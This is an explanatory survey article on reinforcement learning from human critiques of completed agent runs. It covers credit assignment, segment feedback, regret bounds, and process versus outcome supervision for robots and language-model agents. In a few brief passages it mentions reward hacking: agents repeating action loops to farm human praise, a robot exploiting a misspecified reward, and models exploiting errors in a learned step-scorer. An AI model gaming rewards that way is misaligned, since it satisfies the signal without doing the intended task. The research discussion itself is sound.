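# Learning from human critiques of completed agent behaviour

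## What it means to critique a finished run

Learning from critiques is a way to train an artificial agent, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model that uses software tools. The agent attempts a task by itself, then a person reviews what it did and says what was good and bad. A learning algorithm uses those judgements to change the agent's later behaviour. The person does not perform the task or score every move as the agent makes it. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

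### Agents, runs and rewards

At each moment the agent is in some situation, or state (*s*), and picks an action (*a*). The action changes the state, and the agent picks again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick, which may set one action for each state or give each possible action a probability. The record of states and actions from start to finish is a run, or trajectory (*τ*), and any continuous stretch of it is a segment.

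Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to someone's desk in eight steps. In steps 1 to 3 it grips the cup, lifts it and turns towards the desk. In steps 4 and 5 it swings the cup over an open laptop. In steps 6 to 8 it moves past the laptop, lowers the cup and lets go of it beside the person's hand, without having spilled any coffee.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each state, and the total over a run is the run's return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a run of *H* steps as

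$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *γ* gives later rewards less weight. The index *h* starts at zero, so the robot's step 1 is *h* = 0 and its step 8 is *h* = 7. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the robot's designer awards 10 points for delivering the coffee, nothing for any other step, and sets *γ* at 0.9. The run over the laptop then has a return of 10 × 0.9⁷, about 4.8, while a ten-step route around the laptop has a return of 10 × 0.9⁹, about 3.9. The robot will learn to carry coffee over laptops because the designer did not think to penalize it. If the designer takes off 5 points for each step above the laptop, the short route's return falls to about −2.1, and the detour becomes the better route. But someone has to foresee the problem to add that penalty, and Kaufmann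 and colleagues count the difficulty of writing good reward functions among the main reasons for learning from human feedback.

### Why people rarely score every step

A person could take the place of the reward function and give a number after every action. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this usually impractical, because of the effort, the need for an immediate response, and the difficulty of giving consistent numbers.

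Giving eight numbers for one coffee run is manageable, but real controllers make decisions much faster. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) note in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that basic reinforcement learning can need millions of such decisions to find a good policy. No one can score that many. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) asked people to choose between pairs of segments, and one attraction of this method was that it needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

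Timing makes things worse. An algorithm that learns from a reward after each action must either wait for the person or continue and receive the signal late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, or 6 to 24 decisions at their robot's pace. Their algorithm compensates by crediting each signal to what the robot did a fixed number of steps earlier. That helps with reaction time, but it does not establish what the person was reacting to, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out may be one state or a whole sequence of them.

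The problem with consistency is less obvious. MacGlashan and colleagues studied it by recruiting people online to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a goal, quickly and without stepping on green cells. Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group, and in the third round it always took the same passable route, so everyone saw the same first step. People who had just watched a bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched a passable dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one.

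MacGlashan and colleagues think this happens because people score an action by how much better or worse it is than what the agent usually does, not because they are careless. Such scores are sensible feedback for a learner but make a poor reward function, because the same action can gain points at one time and lose them at another. The researchers also cite earlier findings that agents which treat human praise as reward can end up repeating a loop of actions to collect it. A coffee robot praised for lifting the cup, for example, might put it down and lift it again.

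Scores given in longer sessions are similarly inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed recordings of 50 people who had each scored an agent continuously while it learned three visual games, for five or ten minutes a game. The same person gave widely different scores to similar stretches of play. This was clear in a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek, but less so in bowling. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward a beginner for trying and later expect results. However, their plots show only the variation, not its cause, and they name fatigue and lapses of attention as further sources of noise.

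Judging a run after it ends removes the time pressure. It also takes less work, because the person can pause, rewind and skip the dull parts. It improves consistency much less. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people judging any single piece of behaviour tend to use the agent's current policy as an implicit baseline, so someone who has watched the robot drop ten cups may well call the laptop run good.

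### What makes feedback a critique

The same survey sorts human feedback by six attributes, building on an earlier framework by Metz and others. Four of them define critique:

- The human observes the behaviour passively and does not produce or alter any of it.
- The judgement concerns a single instance, without setting it beside another.
- It is explicit: the person means it as feedback.
- Its intent is evaluative, so it says how good the behaviour was, as opposed to what the agent should do or what the task is.

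Critiques can vary in the other two attributes. Their granularity can range from a single action to a segment to a whole run. They can address the behaviour as recorded or an abstract feature of it, such as how close the cup came to the laptop.

The survey's examples span that range. In one system, people label single actions good or bad. Another adds two labels for actions that end the task, one for reaching the goal and one for failing. In others, people judge only whether the finished attempt succeeded. Kaufmann and colleagues also insist that critique differs from a human-supplied reward, even when both are just a plus or a minus. Critique is asynchronous, because the agent does not wait for it, and indirect, because it serves as evidence about what the person wants, from which an algorithm can estimate a reward function.

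Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use nine dimensions and describe critique in nearly the same way. They class it as evaluative, directed at a single target, and about behaviour the person has observed. They limit it to particular instances, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues also allow judgements of abstract features. They also distinguish unprompted feedback from feedback given on request, which affects how to interpret silence. If the person was free to comment on steps 6 to 8 and didn't, the silence may mean approval, but it means nothing if nobody asked about those steps and the person had no chance to comment.

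### The coffee run under seven kinds of feedback

The differences are easiest to see when one person responds to the same run in each of the ways that the literature offers.

| Kind of feedback | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reward | Eight numbers, one after each step: 0, 0, 0, −5, −5, 0, 0, 10 |
| Demonstration | A new run, in which the person guides the robot's arm from counter to desk around the laptop |
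| Comparison | "Run B was better", after watching this run and a second one, B, that goes around the laptop |
| Correction | A replacement for steps 4 and 5 that takes the cup behind the laptop |
| Whole-run verdict | "Bad" |
| Marked segments | Steps 1–3 good, steps 4–5 bad, steps 6–8 good |
| Written critique | "The coffee arrived without a spill, but you carried it over an open laptop, and one drop could have ruined it." |

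The verdict, the marked segments and the written comment are all critiques, but the robot can learn quite different things from each. The verdict takes one word to give, and it applies a bad rating to six harmless steps along with the two risky ones. It is also open to dispute, since the coffee did arrive and another person might have said "good".

To mark segments, a person cuts the run after steps 3 and 5 and labels each of the three pieces, which gives the algorithm a label for all eight actions. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, ask for marks of this kind because runs are rarely all good or all bad. The written comment also gives the reason, which should carry over to a phone or a stack of papers on the same desk. But an algorithm cannot use a sentence directly, so something has to turn the words into a change in the policy.

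None of the three critiques contains a better route. The correction and the demonstration do, but they require more of the person. To give a demonstration, a person must be able to do the task and have an interface for doing it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), who built *RLHF-Blender* to test different kinds of feedback, warn that people may not be able to demonstrate at all in some settings, such as continuous control. Judah, Roy and colleagues met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, which used a real-time strategy game where five soldiers fight five others. People find the soldiers very hard to control in real time, so demonstrations were a poor option, and real-time feedback was hardly easier. Users could still pause a recorded battle and see that a soldier had attacked the wrong target. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate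 the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

A correction takes less effort than a full demonstration because the person changes only what went wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for changes made after the run, and "intervention" for when the person steps in while the agent is still acting. After a correction, the learning algorithm has both the original steps and the better ones, whereas after an intervention it can only estimate what the agent would have done next.

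Comparison is the form of feedback most similar to critique. The person again only watches and judges, but judges two or more runs against each other. This gives them a baseline, which they lack when judging a single run, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings. But each answer carries little information, and the runs must be similar enough to compare. Cui and Niekum add that the two runs may be flawed in different places. If run B spares the laptop but knocks the person's elbow, the robot learns nothing specific about laptops from the answer "B was better".

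### Looser uses of the word

Authors use "critique" to mean different things. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use it for a positive or negative signal about the action the agent has just chosen, given while the agent is still working. In their table of systems, the examples of critique include a robot in a maze that learns from a person's facial expressions. MacGlashan and colleagues use the word in its standard sense in actor-critic algorithms, where the "critic" is software that estimates future reward and its "critiques" are error signals produced without human involvement.

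Kaufmann and colleagues define critique more strictly, though not entirely consistently. Their definition requires explicit feedback, but their examples include brain signals. They put Cui and Niekum's marked segments in a separate class, inter-temporal feedback, which compares different moments of one run. However, in their table that class has the same attributes as critique, except that its granularity is always the segment. Cui and Niekum call the marks critiques and treat them as absolute judgements, where a good segment contains optimal actions and a bad one does not.

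The survey also puts natural language in a class of its own, with descriptive rather than evaluative intent, because people who write comments seldom stop at evaluation. Metz and colleagues imagine an owner telling a household robot that its mop made the carpet wet, which is a judgement of what it did. The owner also tells it to walk around the carpet, which describes something it has not done. The coffee drinker could likewise add "go behind the laptop next time", and the comment would contain both a critique and an instruction.

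From here on, a critique is an explicit judgement of behaviour the agent has already carried out. It can be a verdict, marks on parts of the run, or comments. Signals given while the agent is still acting are called real-time feedback and don't count as critiques. "Critic" refers to a person unless the term is "model critic", and never to the value estimator of an actor-critic algorithm.

### From robot runs to language-model agents

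The idea entered robotics as a supplement to demonstration. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) had a teacher first show a robot the task and then critique the robot's own attempts at it. Judah and colleagues (2010) dropped the demonstration. Ten end-users who did not know the system critiqued the agent, which alternated between critique sessions and practice on its own.

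Both of those methods used the critiques to change the policy directly. In 2018, Cui and Niekum instead used marked segments to infer a reward function, which they hoped would capture the purpose behind the marks and apply to situations nobody had critiqued.

Critiques in words became practical once language models could act on them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 model-generated summaries of Reddit posts, had a model use the comments to revise the summaries, and trained a model on the revisions. Each summary was a single output rather than a run of many actions, so they hardly had to consider which step was to blame.

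It arose again when language models began to work as agents that click, search and call software tools over many turns. By then the critic was often another model. In *SEAgent* (2025), a judge model receives the complete run of an agent that operates a computer and, if the run failed, identifies the first wrong step. Every action before that step is labelled good, and the step itself is labelled a failure. If the judge identified the laptop as the error in the coffee run, steps 1 to 3 would be labelled good, step 4 would be labelled a failure, and steps 5 to 8 would have no label.

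Three methods from the second half of 2026 add written criticism, and in each of them the model critic has privileged information, which the agent cannot see. In *HindSearch* (2026), a judge model receives each failed run of a question-answering search agent together with the correct answer, and writes a short note on what the agent should have done differently. In *CAST* (2026), a teacher model annotates every action of tool-using agents and, where possible, sees the correct sequence of actions. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model critic labels every turn of a finished run as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect turn, it also gives the agent an explanation of the mistake and a better action.

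## How a judgement on a whole run reaches the single actions

A person who judges a run after it ends doesn't have to score every step, but the learning algorithm then has a harder job. It has to make some actions more likely and others less likely, and it may have only a one-word judgement covering dozens of them. Working out which actions caused a good or bad result is called credit assignment. The person can do part of this work by judging smaller pieces of the run.

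### One "bad" and its possible causes

Suppose the person calls a coffee run "bad" whenever at least one step was faulty, and gives that verdict to the eight-step run over the laptop. Each step could be faulty or fine, which makes 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The verdict rules out only the one in which all eight steps are fine, leaving 255 possible explanations.

More runs narrow down the possible explanations. If the robot repeats steps 1 to 3 and 6 to 8 but goes around the laptop in between, and the person says "good", the six repeated steps were not at fault. That leaves step 4, step 5 or both. In another run, the robot might repeat step 4, pull the cup back and then go around the laptop. A "bad" for that run would suggest that step 4 was faulty, although pulling back is a new step and could be at fault instead. Step 5 could still be faulty too.

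So three viewings have not fully settled which actions were bad, even in an easy case where the runs happened to differ in useful places, the robot repeated its steps exactly, and the person applied the same rule each time. Cutting the first run after steps 3 and 5 and judging each part separately would have given all eight actions a label in a single viewing. However, every action in a part gets the same label, so if only step 4 had been faulty, step 5 would still have been labelled "bad".

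### What each level of detail costs

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the two extremes of supervision. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives the full record of a run but no labels on its steps, so it can evaluate a step only by how runs containing it tend to turn out. Under process supervision, it also receives a label for every step, marking it correct or incorrect.

A whole-run verdict is the least feedback a critic can give, but it can still take a lot of work, because someone has to look through the run. *OSReward* (2026), a test set for automatic judges of computer-using agents, required roughly 800 human hours for verdicts alone, including three-way labelling, a review of the labels and a second check of the hard cases.

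When a person judges a run in segments, they make a few judgements per run, and the learner only has to work out how the actions within each segment contributed to its judgement. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, argue that segments are easier to judge than single actions or whole runs. For example, a person rating a drive can consider the junction, the reversing and the parking in turn. The researchers offer this claim as motivation and did not test it on people.

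Labelling every action separately leaves the learner the least to work out, but it takes the most human effort. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, suspect that people might refuse such an endless task. Much of the work is confirming that steps were correct. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for all 5,634 steps of 278 computer-use runs, about 20 per run, and only about 500 steps were errors.

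Judgements of steps are also more open to dispute. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of finished runs by tool-using agents and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. This is good agreement, but both labellers were trained experts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an automatic judge matched human labels less well on process than on outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge.

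### Learning from a total score

Theorists measure the price of late feedback as regret. This is the reward an agent loses over *K* runs compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start:

$$\mathcal{R}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

Here *V*\* is the expected return of the best policy, and *V* with the superscript *π*ₖ is the expected return of the policy used in run *k*. If regret grows like √*K*, the average loss per run shrinks like 1/√*K*, so the agent approaches the best policy.

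Efroni and colleagues studied a fairly generous form of late feedback. After each run the learner knows which actions it took in which states, and it receives one number, the sum of all the rewards. They assume that each action in each state has a fixed average reward and that the score simply adds these up, apart from random noise. Each run then supplies one linear equation:

$$\hat V_k = \sum_{s,a} \hat d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \text{noise}$$

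The count *d̂*ₖ(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the agent took action *a* in state *s* during run *k*, and the rewards *r*(*s*,*a*) are the unknowns. With enough varied runs, the learner can estimate the rewards by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points. The coffee robot's step rewards of 0, 0, 0, −5, −5, 0, 0 and 10 add up to 0, while the detour scores 10. The learner can trace the difference of 10 to the steps that the two runs don't share. It needs a run that contains only one of steps 4 and 5 to divide the difference between them.

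For *S* states, *A* actions and runs of *H* steps, their practical algorithm has the regret bound on the left. The best achievable bound with a reward after every step is on the right:

$$\tilde{O}\left(S^{2}A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}\right) \quad \text{against} \quad \tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{SAK}\right)$$

The symbol *Õ* means that the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. Both bounds grow like √*K*, so a learner that sees only totals still eventually performs close to optimally on average. Its bound is larger by a factor of *S*^(3/2)·*A*·√*H*, but the feedback doesn't account for all of that. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(*SA*) to the randomised method they chose to keep the computation manageable. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 algorithm by Zhang and others that comes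 close to the lowest regret possible with run totals.

### Learning from one good-or-bad label

People seldom hand out accurate totals. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, gave the learner a single binary label per run. They assume that the label follows a logistic model:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

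The vector *φ*(*τ*) is a known description of the run in *d* numbers, and *w* is an unknown set of weights. The higher the score *w*·*φ*(*τ*), the more likely the person is to say "good". The model does not require a reward for each action, because the features may describe the run as a whole. The agent now aims to collect "good" labels instead of reward, so the best policy may depend on what happened earlier in the run.

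Over *N* runs, the leading part of their regret bound is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\left(d^3 + B^{3/2}\right)\right]\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where *B* limits the size of *w*. They compare this with √(*HSAN*) for rewards after every step. (Their rewards are on a different scale from those of Efroni and colleagues, so the two papers' bounds cannot be set side by side.) Learning again proceeds at the √*N* rate, with extra factors in front. The main algorithm may also be too slow to run, and the faster variant needs stronger assumptions and more runs.

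The important factor is *κ*, which measures how flat the logistic curve gets and can be as large as *e*^*B*. Under this model, a run with a score of 0 gets a "good" label half the time and a run with a score of 3 gets one about 95% of the time, so the learner can soon tell from the labels which is better. Runs with scores of 5 and 8 differ in quality by the same amount, but they get a "good" label 99.3% and 99.97% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell them apart.

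### What cutting the run gains

Du and colleagues divided each run into *m* equal segments and worked out what happens as *m* grows. In one version the learner receives a good-or-bad label for each segment, with a probability that follows the same logistic curve applied to the segment's total reward. The regret bound then contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward a single step can have. Their experiments used *H* = 100 and *r*ₘₐₓ = 0.5, which gives these values:

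| Segments per run | Steps behind each label | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 72 billion |
| 2 | 50 | about 270,000 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12 |
| 20 | 5 | about 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.3 |

When rewards have the same sign, they add up over a long segment until the total reaches the flat part of the curve, where the label is nearly always "good" or nearly always "bad". Short segments stay on the steep part, where labels vary with quality. In simulations with nine states, five actions and 30,000 runs, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

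Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size in the worst case. Their proof needs a number of runs that also grows exponentially, to more than 10²¹ for one label per run in the nine-state setting. In practice, if a person says "good" to every run, the agent learns nothing from the verdicts, and judging smaller pieces may bring out differences. People tend to judge an agent against what it usually does, which might help because it pulls scores back towards the middle of the curve. But it also breaks the assumption that the rewards behind the labels stay fixed.

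The result is quite different if the person reports each segment's total reward as a number. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound is then about *SA*√(*HK*) for any value of *m*. More segments mean more observations, but each observation covers fewer steps. The agent needs to estimate the return of a whole run, and for that purpose the two effects cancel out. So finer segments help when the critic gives thumbs up or down, as human critics usually do, but hardly help when the critic can add up the rewards exactly.

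Liu and colleagues extended both results to problems with too many states to list, where the learner describes each situation by a set of features. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut a run into segments. Adapting the cuts to the run's features gained little, and equal segments gave the best bound.

That finding does not apply when a human chooses the cuts. Four equal segments would split the coffee run into steps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Each of the two middle segments would have one step over the laptop and one harmless step, so the learner would need further runs to tell that steps 3 and 6 were harmless. A person who cuts after steps 3 and 5, as Cui and Niekum's interface allows, shows the learner where the behaviour changed, which the cuts in these theoretical models do not.

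### People marking the steps of a finished solution

The same choice arises when language models solve mathematics problems, where the written solution is the run and each line is a step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed people a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The people marked the first step that contained a major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mark correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. After removing unreliable data, they had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels, so one mark produced about six labels on average.

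The shortcut suits mathematics, where later lines usually build on the mistake. In the coffee run, it would mark steps 6 to 8 as incorrect along with the laptop steps, although the robot put the cup down correctly.

The researchers trained one reward model, a program that scores solutions, on the human step labels and another on whether the final answer was right. They then used each model to help pick the best of 96 attempts at a problem. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came from faulty reasoning.

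| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that good reasoning requires feedback on the process or a reward model that emulates it. But the large drop in reasoning errors, from 19.8% to 11.4%, comes from imitating human solutions, which are demonstrations. Human critiques are used only in the last row, where they improve the reasoning by less than a percentage point, well within the disagreement between raters. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps without being trained on step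 labels, since its scores agreed with those labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

OpenAI researchers found a much larger benefit with harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people rate each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions for labelling that their current reward model had rated highly.

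The finished reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while a reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority vote. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another attempt wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is.

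This comparison was not well controlled, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. A fair test needed more labels than the researchers could afford to collect from people, so they used the large step-trained model as the critic. It labelled identical sets of solutions, either step by step or with one verdict each, and smaller reward models trained on the step labels did better at every amount of data. The best-controlled evidence for step labels in this work therefore comes from a model critic. The researchers used the labels only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

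### Step labels and outcome rewards since 2025

Training then moved the other way, towards checking only the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes how DeepSeek-R1 and similar systems learned to reason from this check alone. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at a problem, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and applies the result equally to every token, or word fragment, in the attempt, without identifying the faulty step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are appealing because, although sparse, they are reliable and hard to cheat if the checker is sound, while a learned step-scorer can be biased and the model in training may exploit its errors.

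Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) support the same side with a theoretical argument in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the length of the run, *H*. They suspect that any advantage of step labels in practice comes from weak algorithms. The polynomial factors could still matter a lot, since a factor of *H*² would be 64 for the coffee run and 10,000 for an agent that takes 100 turns.

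Human step labels still have one clear strength in locating errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K found mistakes better than one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a language model. It also beat one trained on Monte Carlo labels, which rate a step by how often new continuations from it reach the right answer. Human labels gave no advantage in picking the best answer, where accuracy averaged 64.9% with them and 65.3% with the language model's labels.

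Even the lead in locating errors may not last. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason about a solution, label each step and then predict whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded only the final prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, against 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K. The two started from different base models, so the fairer measure is the newer model's improvement over its own score of 60.3 before this training, which is still large. Uesato and colleagues had seen something similar four years earlier, when a reward model trained on outcomes turned out to be checking steps.

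Fan and colleagues also work out when this should succeed. Let *D* be the true outcome, *Y* the true step labels, *R* what the judge model knows before it starts to reason, *Z* its written reasoning, and *P*ₑ how often its prediction is wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information about the steps the reasoning must contain. It is large if the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the judge still predicts it well, and the step labels nearly determine it. Mathematics meets the last condition because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. The coffee run does not meet it if the outcome is only whether the coffee arrived. In that case, a judge model could predict every outcome without considering the laptop.

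Agent runs tend to have this looser connection, and the same training helped much less on them, raising the model's accuracy at finding the first error on AgentProcessBench from 43.7% to 49.1%. Whole-run feedback is also weakest on these runs. Zhang puts their length at 10 to more than 100 turns, and one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

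Wan and colleagues tried adding step scores to the reward for computer-using agents. Their model judge rates the whole run and classifies every step, and the reward is the run's score plus twice the average step score. Agents trained this way had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained on the usual rule-based check of the outcome. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the step scores, because the judge's verdicts on whole runs also differed from those of the rules. The average also discards the location of the error, and GRPO again gives every step the same credit. Knowing the location might not have helped much, because on the human-labelled runs the judge found only a third of the faulty steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were fine.

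## Changing the policy directly from actions marked good or bad

Once a person has marked parts of a run as good or bad, the most direct way to use the marks is to adjust the policy, without using a reward function, so that the agent repeats the good actions and avoids the bad ones. How the adjustment works depends on the form of the policy, and the earliest method used one of the simplest forms.

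### Blaming the demonstration that the robot copied

In the 2007 work of Argall and colleagues, the robot stored the teacher's demonstrations as pairs of situations and the actions the teacher took in them. It used a nearest-neighbour policy, finding the stored situation most similar to its own and copying the teacher's action. After the robot's own attempt, the teacher flagged parts of the run as good or bad.

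Every action in a bad chunk came from some stored pair, so the algorithm can tell which pairs to blame. It keeps them, but makes them count as further away. In simplified form, the robot copies the action from the pair *i* with the smallest value of

$$m_i \cdot d(s, s_i)$$

where *d* is the distance between the robot's situation *s* and the stored situation *s*ᵢ. The multiplier *m*ᵢ starts at 1 and grows when the teacher flags an action that came from pair *i*.

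Suppose the coffee robot has two relevant pairs, one at distance 2 in which the teacher swung the cup straight across an empty desk, and one at distance 3 in which the teacher went around an obstacle. The robot copies the nearer one and carries the cup over the laptop. If the teacher's flag raises that pair's multiplier to 1.6, its distance becomes 3.2, and next time the robot goes around. The critique only shrinks the range of situations in which the robot copies the flagged demonstration. On an empty desk exactly like the teacher's, the robot will still swing straight across, because the distance to that pair is zero and multiplying it by 1.6 leaves it at zero.

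Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009), in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, call this method binary critiquing. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to intercept a ball, and after the critiques the robot was more successful and more efficient than its teacher. A robot can outperform its teacher if the demonstrations vary in quality, because the better ones replace the worse ones. But it can only copy actions that someone demonstrated, so if nobody showed it a way around the laptop, the flags will only move it from one bad option to another.

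The 2009 paper's second method removes that limit by having the teacher correct the poor stretches, which produces actions that were not in the demonstrations. On a Segway robot, corrections worked at least as well as further demonstrations. Argall points out in a thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*, that both methods have a practical advantage because the teacher can give feedback on the recorded run. To demonstrate a better action, the teacher would have to bring the robot back to the situation where it went wrong, which is difficult with a mobile robot and often impossible.

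### Alternating critique with practice

Judah and colleagues started without demonstrations. Instead, the user could point out good actions, and the agent could discover them by practising.

In the critique stage, the user watches a recording of the agent's latest attempt, scrolls back and forth, and marks actions as good or bad. The user may mark any action that was available at that moment, including ones the agent didn't take. Calling an untaken action good is a small correction, by the definitions used here, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the critiques proper. In the practice stage, the agent makes ten more attempts. Each has an 80% chance of following the current policy, and otherwise follows a more random version of it. The algorithm then looks for the policy weights *θ* that maximise

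$$J_\lambda(\theta, C, T) = \lambda\,U(\theta, T) - (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, C)$$

*C* is the set of all critiques so far and *T* is the set of all practice runs. *U* estimates the reward the policy would earn, and *L* measures how poorly the policy matches the marks. The agent learns only from practice when *λ* = 1 and only from critiques when *λ* = 0.

Estimating *U* takes some care, because the practice runs came from older policies. The algorithm therefore takes a weighted average of the rewards *R*ⱼ from those runs:

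$$U(\theta, T) = \frac{\sum_j w_j R_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p_\theta(T_j)}{p_{\theta_j}(T_j)}$$

Each run's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, so a run that has become twice as likely counts twice as much. The environment's randomness appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the agent doesn't need a model of the environment.

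The best *λ* varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the marks, and Judah and colleagues found it hard to fix a schedule in advance. Their algorithm therefore tries 11 values from 0 to 1 in every cycle, finds the best policy for each, runs those policies, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. This gives some protection against a careless critic, since a policy that followed misleading marks would tend to earn less reward and be discarded.

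### Any-label learning

Users rarely mark every action. They might mark the agent's action as bad and one alternative as good, and leave eight others unmarked. If the algorithm treated the marked alternative as the only good one, it would train the policy to choose that action over others that may be just as good, which would make learning harder for no benefit.

Judah and colleagues begin with an ideal user who has in mind a set *O*(*s*) of actions for each state, all equally good and all better than the rest. If the user revealed the whole set, the policy would only have to choose some member of it. The goal would be to maximise

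$$\prod_i \pi_\theta(O(s_i) \mid s_i), \qquad \pi_\theta(O(s) \mid s) = \sum_{a \in O(s)} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

They call this any-label learning, in which a program has to output only one of the correct labels, and any of them will do. In the more familiar multi-label problem, it has to output all of them, as when it lists every object in a photograph. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. It starts from human corrections and trains the policy towards a set of desirable actions around each correction, so that the policy doesn't fit a single noisy example too closely.

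Real users reveal only part of *O*(*s*), so the method adds a model of the user, which gives the probability that each action belongs to the set:

$$q(a \in O(s)) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon^{+} & \text{if the user marked } a \text{ good} \\ \varepsilon^{-} & \text{if the user marked } a \text{ bad} \\ \delta & \text{if the user did not mark } a \end{cases}$$

The noise rate *ε*⁺ is the chance that a good mark is a mistake, and *ε*⁻ is the chance that a bad mark is. The bias *δ* is the chance that an unmarked action is good.

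The algorithm can now work out the expected likelihood, which is the probability that the policy picks a good action, averaged over every set the user might have had in mind. With ten actions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets for each state, but there is no need to go through them. An action's probability counts in exactly those sets that contain it, so the order of the sums can change:

$$\sum_{O} Q(O) \sum_{a \in O} \pi(a) \;=\; \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, q(a \in O)$$

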